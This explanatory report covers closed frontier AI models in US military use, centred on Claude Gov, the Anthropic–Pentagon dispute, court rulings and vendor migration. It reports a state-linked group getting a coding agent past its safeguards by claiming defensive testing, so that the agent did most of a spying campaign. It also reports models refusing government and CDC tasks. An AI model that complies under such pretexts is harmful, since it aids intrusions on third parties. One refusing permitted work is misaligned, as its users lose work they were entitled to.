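# Closed frontier AI models in military and intelligence use and their effect on the balance of capability

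## What a closed frontier model is and what it could change

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable at the time. Most people know such models as public products that almost anyone can sign up to use, such as ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. Other frontier models are not available to the public. Some run on classified networks, which governments reserve for secret and top-secret information and keep separate from the internet. Some are available only to organisations that the developer selects, and others are used only inside the company that trained them. A state with access to such a model may be able to do things in intelligence work or cyber operations that its rivals cannot, and some writers expect a large enough lead to undermine nuclear deterrence. Whether they are right depends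 on what the developer or the state withholds and how soon someone else has a replacement.

### How developers build and run a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its weights, the numbers inside the function, determine what it produces. In training, computers use the function to predict each next word in a huge body of text, compare the prediction with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact, programming and reasoning. Engineers call the result a base model, and training it is the expensive part. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

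In post-training, the next stage, developers show the base model examples of good answers, give it tasks that a person or a program can score, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This costs far less than base training and shapes the model's manner, specialised skills and refusals. The model's safeguards consist of these refusals and separate filters that screen requests and answers.

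The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without asking the developer, though a large model can require many chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip's memory can hold, so even one copy needs a cluster of chips. Serving thousands of analysts at once takes many copies.

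### Three kinds of closed model

In the industry, "closed" usually describes a public model whose weights are private, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps the weights, but an outsider with an account, including a foreign intelligence officer, can still measure what the model does, try to get past its safeguards with prompts, and train another model on its answers (distillation). Outsiders can do none of this with a model that the general public cannot use, whoever holds the weights. Such models are closed in a stricter sense, and they come in three kinds.

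| Kind | Who can use it | Who holds the weights | What outsiders can observe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government variant | Approved state customers | The developer, with a working copy at the agency or its contractor | Announcements, redacted contracts, court records, officials' remarks | Claude Gov (Anthropic) |
| Restricted-access model | Organisations the developer selects, sometimes with government approval | As a rule, only the developer | The developer's test results, some outside evaluations, partners' accounts | Mythos (Anthropic) |
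| Unreleased model | The developer's staff, perhaps a few invited experts | Only the developer | Whatever the company discloses, plus leaks | The undisclosed OpenAI model that came second in a 2025 programming contest |

A government variant is a commercial model that the developer trains further or configures for a state. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) claims fewer refusals when users work with classified material, greater proficiency in languages that matter to national security, and better understanding of intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. It gives no test scores, so readers cannot use it to verify these improvements or judge their size.

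More is known about how the model runs, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon for blacklisting it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic only supplies the model and cannot then see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut the evidence for this. The developer of a government variant therefore depends largely on what its customers choose to report to learn how the model is used. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government in a parallel case on 25 September 2026, holding that the defence secretary had stayed within his authority.

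Mythos, the example of restricted access, went to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work from April 2026. Unreleased models are the hardest to judge. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) mention the OpenAI entry that took second place at the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals. Outsiders often have only a contest result like this to go on. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that if outsiders cannot assess the most advanced unreleased models, they also cannot assess what a thief could do with them.

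A model can move between these kinds. It may start unreleased, then go to selected partners and later to the public. It may also stay inside the company for its whole life, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes. An unreleased model can still shape public products. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep a large base model to themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the interviewees are close to the work.

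### Which layer is closed

A rival needs only a substitute for a closed model that is good enough to do the same specified task, not an exact copy. It has to obtain only what it lacks, which could be the base model, the secret training data, the post-training, the removal of safeguards, or permission to use a model for that task.

The base model costs the most to replace from scratch. A rival can train its own, steal the weights, or download an open-weight model and accept whatever gap remains. Military developers in both the US and China have already used open-weight models. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes Defense Llama, which the US company Scale AI built for use in government-controlled environments, and ChatBIT, a Chinese model for open-source intelligence. Both start from Llama, a family of models that the US company Meta let anyone download. At that level, the base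 model gave neither country an advantage.

Post-training takes skill and well-chosen examples, but a university group can do it. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, adapted a language model for South Korean defence. They gathered military doctrine and government documents, wrote instructions and answers based on doctrine and a decade of defence news, added a set of preferred and rejected responses, and built a test. They report that the model does well on defence questions and that its general abilities remain competitive. Nobody has run their model and Claude Gov, a government variant, on the same test, so we don't know how the two compare.

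Secret data is different because a rival cannot download it or work it out from doctrine manuals. Until recently, language models were hardly ever trained on it. An analyst could put a classified report into the prompt and get an answer based on it, but doing so did not change the model's weights. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to place a copy of a commercial model in an accredited data centre and train it further on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Officials wanted to try the method on unclassified data first, which suggests that they did not yet know how much it would help.

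Intelligence agencies give each analyst only the secrets that the job requires. A model trained on everyone's secrets might repeat them to anyone, which is also a security problem. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that with such an assistant "compartmentalization goes out the window". A rival could copy this layer exactly only through espionage. It would more probably train a model on its own secrets, which cover different targets.

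Removing a model's safeguards gives users access to skills it already has. This adds no new knowledge to the model, but it can still matter in practice. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. The Pentagon wanted to go further with OpenAI. Biddle obtained a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the signed agreement does not contain it.

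Rivals have other ways to get past safeguards. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state told Anthropic's public coding agent that the work was defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the agent then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Operators running an open-weight model on their own machines can also retrain it to refuse fewer requests.

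Permission is the easiest layer to remove or restore, because a letter is enough to do either. In June 2026 a US licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models for every user, though the models themselves had not changed. A user who loses permission can look for another supplier the same day.

### Why military models start from commercial ones

The best-documented military models are adaptations of existing models, and cost helps to explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a two-year Pentagon agreement in 2025 worth at most $200 million. Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion that year, according to the Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski use. A defence ministry that buys an adapted model benefits from spending it could hardly match. It also gets general language and programming skills that a model learns from ordinary text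 and would learn poorly from a classified archive.

The other reason is how quickly the lead changes hands. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week, and that relying on one supplier had been a mistake. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had by then moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to competitors' models. A ministry with a single home-made model would find such a switch much harder.

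For these reasons, training a secret model from scratch would be expensive for a state and perhaps unattractive. It could still be possible for a rich state, and public evidence can neither confirm nor rule out that such a model exists. The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that there is no such model, because the public record is poor even for acknowledged programmes. For example, the contract that Biddle obtained was heavily redacted, and a government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then told him hours later to disregard the confirmation. Outsiders might notice the chips, electricity and specialists that a very large training run would need, but they might not.

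### Three parts of the capability balance

Comparisons between states often focus on who has the best model, which testers can measure where they have access. The balance also depends on who can use a good model at scale, which requires chips, money and permission. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that in cyber defence the benefits go to those who can "access, afford and operate the most capable systems". The Pentagon has pushed hard for use at scale. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the Pentagon's internal platform.

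The third part is who has built the models into working institutions, and an account on the platform does little to achieve that. An anonymous US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home yielded as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this mostly to missing connections. The government platform had no programming interface, no way to build agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps) and no access to the inbox.

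The gains can be large when teams adapt a model to a task by hand. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. His team sat in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an agent that cut one of their cyber tasks from 100 hours to 15. Each of these figures is one interested person's account, but they describe twelvefold and nearly sevenfold gains from changes in how people could use a model. A state with the second-best model and well-adapted institutions could plausibly get more from AI than the owner of the best one.

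### Deterrence and what a lead might do to it

The largest claims about closed models concern nuclear weapons. A state's second-strike force is the nuclear weapons it could still use after a first strike, typically those on submarines at sea or on mobile launchers, which are hard to find. Deterrence depends on that force because an attacker who expects devastating retaliation has no reason to attack. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build a force that would let it do so.

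Better tracking and missile defences can reduce the number of warheads a state could land in retaliation. Suppose a state has *N* warheads, a first strike destroys a share *d* of them, and missile defences stop a share *i* of the surviving warheads it launches. If it launches all the survivors, *N*(1 − *d*)(1 − *i*) warheads arrive. With invented figures of 200 warheads, 80 per cent destroyed and 10 per cent intercepted, 36 get through. If better tracking raises the share destroyed to 95 per cent and better defences raise the share intercepted to 50 per cent, five get through. Five warheads would still be a catastrophe, but a leader in a crisis might risk a first strike if the expected retaliation were five warheads rather than 36.

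Amadori and colleagues call the view that AI could change these numbers decisively the "dominance doctrine". The argument usually has three steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so a small lead compounds. Second, the leader turns its lead into weapons and defences, including missile defence and cyberattacks that can disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Third, the leader can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. All three steps have to hold, and the leader has to complete the last two before others catch up. People in what the same paper calls the replacement camp reject the second step. They expect AI to automate much work without giving any one state a military technology that overcomes all others. The paper classifies expert opinion but does not test which camp is right.

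A rival that cannot inspect a closed model has to guess at *d* and *i*, and may be alarmed by an advantage that does not exist.

### What to ask of each case

It helps to know first what a closed model's developer has withheld, because a rival without a licence would need to make a very different effort from one without the base model.

In July 2026, British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading US models. They switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap they found was wider than the one ordinary customers of those models would have seen.

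The next measure is how long the gap lasted. It can have two values, the time until another company has a comparable model and the time until anyone can download the weights of one.

Last is who gained, and the answer can differ for the best model, for use at scale and for working institutions.

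## Claude Gov and its replacements on the Pentagon's classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the government variant, in March 2025, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. These dates come from facts that both sides accepted before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic announced Claude Gov on 6 June 2025, saying that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed it. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to competitors' models. Claude Gov has the fullest public record of any government variant, covering both how a state acquires such a model and what happens when it stops using it.

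### What Anthropic changed in the model

Only one of the improvements Anthropic lists, the lower rate of refusals on classified material, is a change to the safeguards. The others are skills that post-training can add, in languages and dialects, intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. Anthropic did not claim that Claude Gov reasons or programs better than the public Claude. It published no test scores and did not name the base model or describe the material used for the further training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "enhanced proficiency" in a language means a few more correct answers or a new ability.

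More is known about the safeguards because of the lawsuit. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs systems that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the second layer is much weaker. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy is a contract term that Anthropic can't enforce by technical means.

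That policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. These broader permissions are the best-documented difference between the two products, but they do not show that the government version was more capable.

The Pentagon probably knows how Claude Gov compares with the commercial version of Claude. Before a new version goes into use, the department and the cloud companies hosting it run prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baseline models and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, and the results are not public. The only feedback that has become public is praise. Anthropic's head of public-sector business told the court that government customers had only ever given positive feedback on performance, and Pete Hegseth,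 the defence secretary, told the company in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The government did not dispute either account. Both suggest that the government was satisfied, but they don't show how Claude Gov compares with the commercial version.

A Claude model does not change once it is installed. Engineers cannot patch it like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which must pass the same tests. After approval, a classified copy therefore falls behind as Anthropic releases new public versions.

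### The 2025 contracts

Before Anthropic could support classified projects, a Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months and then gave it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025, Anthropic received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. In August, the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. This extended it well beyond the classified users for whom Anthropic had announced it two months earlier.

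The four agreements paid for prototypes. According to Biddle, the companies were to adapt their best models for uses that included logistics, intelligence decisions and "warfighting" in general. Early in 2026 the Pentagon tried to widen these agreements and deploy the models across its classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, later told reporters that the department had until then been "solely reliant on one model".

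The clause calling for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI dates from this expansion and appears in a contract version labelled P00003. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and a developer can lower it by further training or by removing filters. Biddle also obtained a document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day. In his records request, he had asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft.

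OpenAI denies having accepted the clause and calls the released text an early draft. The Pentagon also denies having agreed to it, and an aide to Michael blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract. Both accounts could be true if the two sides negotiated several texts under one version number. But both have reasons to deny the clause, and neither has released an unredacted final contract. The documents show that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, but not whether it got one.

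### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

The dispute with Anthropic began in the autumn of 2025 over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models. The department wanted Claude on the platform and told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision, and for mass surveillance of Americans.

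From December to early March, Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft wording. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. He threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second would mean that Anthropic was essential to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and a little over an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new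 contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, that mistakes could be grave, and that the developer understood the model's failures better than its customers did. On surveillance, it argued that limiting use to "lawful" purposes protects people only as well as the law does. Congress and the courts made the existing rules before a machine could read and combine records on a whole population. A model might also gather more information about Americans than its user meant to request.

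MeriTalk reports that at a November 2026 conference, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagined an AI system with access to a military's maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployments. If asked which units would soon be in trouble, the system could produce an assessment of weaknesses that no single document contained. AI can combine separate records about citizens in the same way, even if the government obtained each of them legally.

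Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. On this account, the dispute was about who decides which uses are allowed. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, even if the company always said yes. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty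 in operations.

Michael also raised the danger of depending on one supplier. A department with a single model on its networks is vulnerable if the supplier objects to how it uses the model or if the model falls behind. This is a good argument for buying from several companies but a weaker one for blacklisting one of them, since Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another vendor and the department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers. The government replied that these powers would not reach Anthropic as a subcontractor inside other companies' products. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no sign that Hegseth had relied on that reason at the time and noted that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover subcontractors too.

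Michael has since described the limits more broadly. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the remarks. He may have been referring to terms Anthropic had offered to drop, because the court found that only two limits were in dispute when the talks failed.

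### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

The military used Claude throughout the dispute. In an April 2026 order, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that the Pentagon began using it in 2024 in connection with "various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court did not name the operations.

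Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article, cites an Al Jazeera report that the US used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. CNBC, in a report relayed by Freedom Bunker, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks had collapsed. Officials have confirmed less than these reports claim. According to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the military confirms using such tools and says humans make the final decisions.

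A model can support an operation by translating intercepted messages, summarising reports or proposing targets, and these tasks make very different demands on it. Its use in an operation does not show that the operation would have gone worse with another model. The reports are fair evidence that Claude had become part of military work, but they do little to show that it gave the United States an advantage.

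One such episode contributed directly to the dispute. After Trump and Hegseth announced the blacklisting, Michael set out the government's reasons in a memorandum of 2 March, in which he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to one of the department's software suppliers. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done anything to stop the use, and Amodei had assured the department before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use.

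### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, other subversion | Sabotage, unwanted functions, extraction of data, other manipulation |
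| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, two to one |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands |

In California, Lin held that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not at positions stated openly in a contract negotiation. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The process counted against the government too. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the only assessment on file was four pages by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

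The government's account of the danger had also shifted. On 17 March 2026 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later his second declaration dealt only with the risk in future versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually said the department's true concern was a "poisoned" update, not real-time access. Lin answered that many suppliers of defence software could put something harmful in an update if they wanted to, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

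The D.C. Circuit started from the broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The government did not have to show hostile intent because the 2018 law refers to any person. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer that trains a model to behave in certain ways is manipulating it, whatever the developer's motives.

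The majority agreed that Anthropic could not reach Claude Gov after deployment. But according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited cases in which the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial Claude. On free speech, the majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation and that its public advocacy had played no part. It treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless.

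Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reading of section 3252 without rejecting it. Differences in statutory wording explain much of the split, but the courts contradict each other on motive and on how much the missing procedure mattered.

The majority's concern has a technical basis. Nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do, and tests before deployment can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The same is true of every large language model, including those that have replaced Claude, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others'.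 The remaining question is whether the department can trust a supplier that insists on limits. Courts usually leave that judgement to the executive, especially in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic relies on her opinion in its 13 October request for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority has turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice and response rules, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. On 18 November the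 government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

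For now, both rulings apply. The injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the department can still order contractors to remove Claude under section 4713. Mondaq advises contractors that they have no duty to remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Moving to other models

The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week, but the military's classified systems took more than half a year to switch. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that fell at the start of September. On 10 September, with about 90 per cent of the work moved, Michael promised to move the rest by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". Maven, supplied by the software company Palantir,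 is the department's AI platform for intelligence and targeting, so some of the most sensitive work was among the first to move.

The replacements came from companies that already held Pentagon contracts. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems. The department had made new agreements with AI suppliers in May, and the time needed to approve a model for classified use reportedly fell from 18 months or more to under three. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

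The migration may not be complete. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". His answer did not rule out other uses. The government was also talking to Anthropic about Mythos, the company's restricted cyber model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

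The Pentagon needed about six months to replace Claude Gov, even with three willing domestic suppliers, contracts already in place and the political will to hurry. This gives a rough measure of how long substitution takes under favourable conditions. Nobody has published a comparison of the work before and after the change. Michael says it has "been great", but he led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that justified excluding it. If he is right that the new models do the job, Claude Gov's military value did not depend on anything only Anthropic could provide. A foreign state that lost its only American supplier would have a harder time, because it could not simply switch to another.

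### Are the government variants ahead of public models?

Two accounts from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. The anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. But Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both.

The official was talking about GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, and mostly blamed its missing connections. Michael was talking about Maven, where Palantir had built models into the software that analysts use. The official compared a public model with good tools to government models with poor ones, while Michael compared two government deployments. Neither comparison tested a government variant and a public model on the same task with the same tools.

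Each account has further weaknesses. Michael compared new versions of ChatGPT with a Claude model that the department was removing. An installed model doesn't improve, so his users may have preferred ChatGPT only because it was newer. The official's figures are one person's estimate of their own productivity, which people often judge badly. The official may also have lacked tools that colleagues had. A Navy photograph in Vincent's article shows a July session in Hawaii where the GenAI.mil task force taught sailors to build agents.

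The official's subscription is a small sign that some staff did not want to give Claude up. It is weak evidence of Claude's quality, because people tend to prefer a tool they know. A second official in the same article had barred staff from bringing work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

A fair test would change one thing at a time. The department could first give the public and government versions of a model the same unclassified tasks and tools, so that any difference in results would be due to the model. It could then measure the gain from adding agents and a connection to the inbox, then classified documents, and finally the requests that the public version refuses. The Pentagon's own evaluations may come close to the first step, but no results are public, so the evidence for each part's effect is indirect.

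Nothing in the evidence suggests that the variants lead commercial models in general ability, and some of it suggests that they trail. They start as commercial models, are tested, and then stop changing. Faster approval would shorten the delay but not remove it. Michael feared that a sole supplier might not have "kept up with the frontier", which suggests that the department measures itself against the commercial frontier and worries about falling behind it. Anthropic's claims about dialects and intelligence documents may well be true, but a model can be better at those and still be a version behind in everything else.

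In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Superintelligence Office, and the office's head spoke of "sovereign superintelligence". But the office's mission did not change, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, which relays a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense. Its GenAI.mil platform gives service members access to commercial models.

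The government's tools were behind in at least some offices, though small teams have shown how fast that can change. Captain Ryan Hetrick's group, which built the Army's cyber agent, also built an agent for the White House's World Cup task force. Hetrick says it cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. His team uses GenAI.mil, Maven and a central data platform, so it did this with models the department already had.

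The classified systems have a clear advantage in access to data. A public Claude, however capable, can't answer a question about a classified report that nobody may show it. An older model connected to years of such reports could be far more useful to an intelligence analyst than the newest public one. Because that advantage comes from the archive and the secure network, another model on the same network has it too, which helps to explain how the Pentagon could change suppliers without starting again.

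The last difference is that Claude Gov's users had permission to ask for help with offensive cyber operations, under terms that commercial customers did not have. A rival government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need Anthropic's permission, but it lacks any advantage the best American model has over that model.

The Pentagon has planned to train models on classified data, but it had not begun when The Decoder described the plan. This training could put some of what the archive now adds through the prompt into the model's weights. A new supplier would then have to train its own model on the same material before it could take over.

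## Models for weapons laboratories and unreleased models for science

Any model on a classified network can use the data there, and the archives of the US nuclear weapons laboratories are among the hardest to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied models to these laboratories in 2025. The laboratories announced which models they had but revealed little about the results. By contrast, in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it did not release.

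### OpenAI and Anthropic at the weapons laboratories

The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories look after American nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Livermore assesses the stockpile every year and quantifies its confidence that the weapons still meet military requirements, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship* (2024).

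In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. The models were running by 28 August, according to *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3 and said that researchers at the NNSA laboratories share Venado. One use is studying how plutonium ages, as Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, so the laboratories need to know how long a weapon's core stays reliable.

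ChatGPT subscribers had been using o3 since April 2025, and OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-5, three weeks before the Venado announcement. Outsiders did not have access to the copy of o3 on the classified machine or to the material that scientists gave it.

OpenAI kept some say over how the laboratories use its models. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories*, it promised to conduct a "careful and selective review" of nuclear uses and to have its researchers with security clearances advise on safety. Such a review can rule out a kind of use in advance, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI sees what scientists type.

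Livermore chose a different supplier, Anthropic, and in July 2025 extended Claude to about 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff for work that included nuclear deterrence and materials science, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists*. FedScoop reports that the expansion followed a pilot. The lab's deployment uses Claude for Enterprise, a commercial product, so it is not evidence of a government variant or of Claude running on a classified weapons network.

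Neither announcement shows which models the laboratories run in late 2026. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and o3 is now several generations old.

The Energy Department's wider programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission. Anthropic describes its part in the Mission mostly as a hope for "potential future arrangements". Its earlier work with the department includes the Livermore deployment and a classifier built with the NNSA to spot nuclear risks. At least one Mission project involves weapons work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* gives Aires Tide as an early example, a joint effort with Sandia, Los Alamos and the Kansas City National Security Campus that covers design, manufacturing and flight testing.

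These accounts describe access and purposes, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether a model has improved any weapons research. If one had, the laboratory would have good reason to keep that secret.

### Retrieving secret documents and training on them

A model can answer questions from secret documents without being trained on them. First, software splits the archive into short passages, and a small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a scientist asks, for example, how a certain alloy has changed over forty years in storage, the small model turns the question into a vector too. The software excludes passages that the scientist has no clearance to read and ranks the rest by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *d*, a common score is *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|),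 which reaches 1 when the directions match exactly. The software then pastes the top few passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them without any change to its weights.

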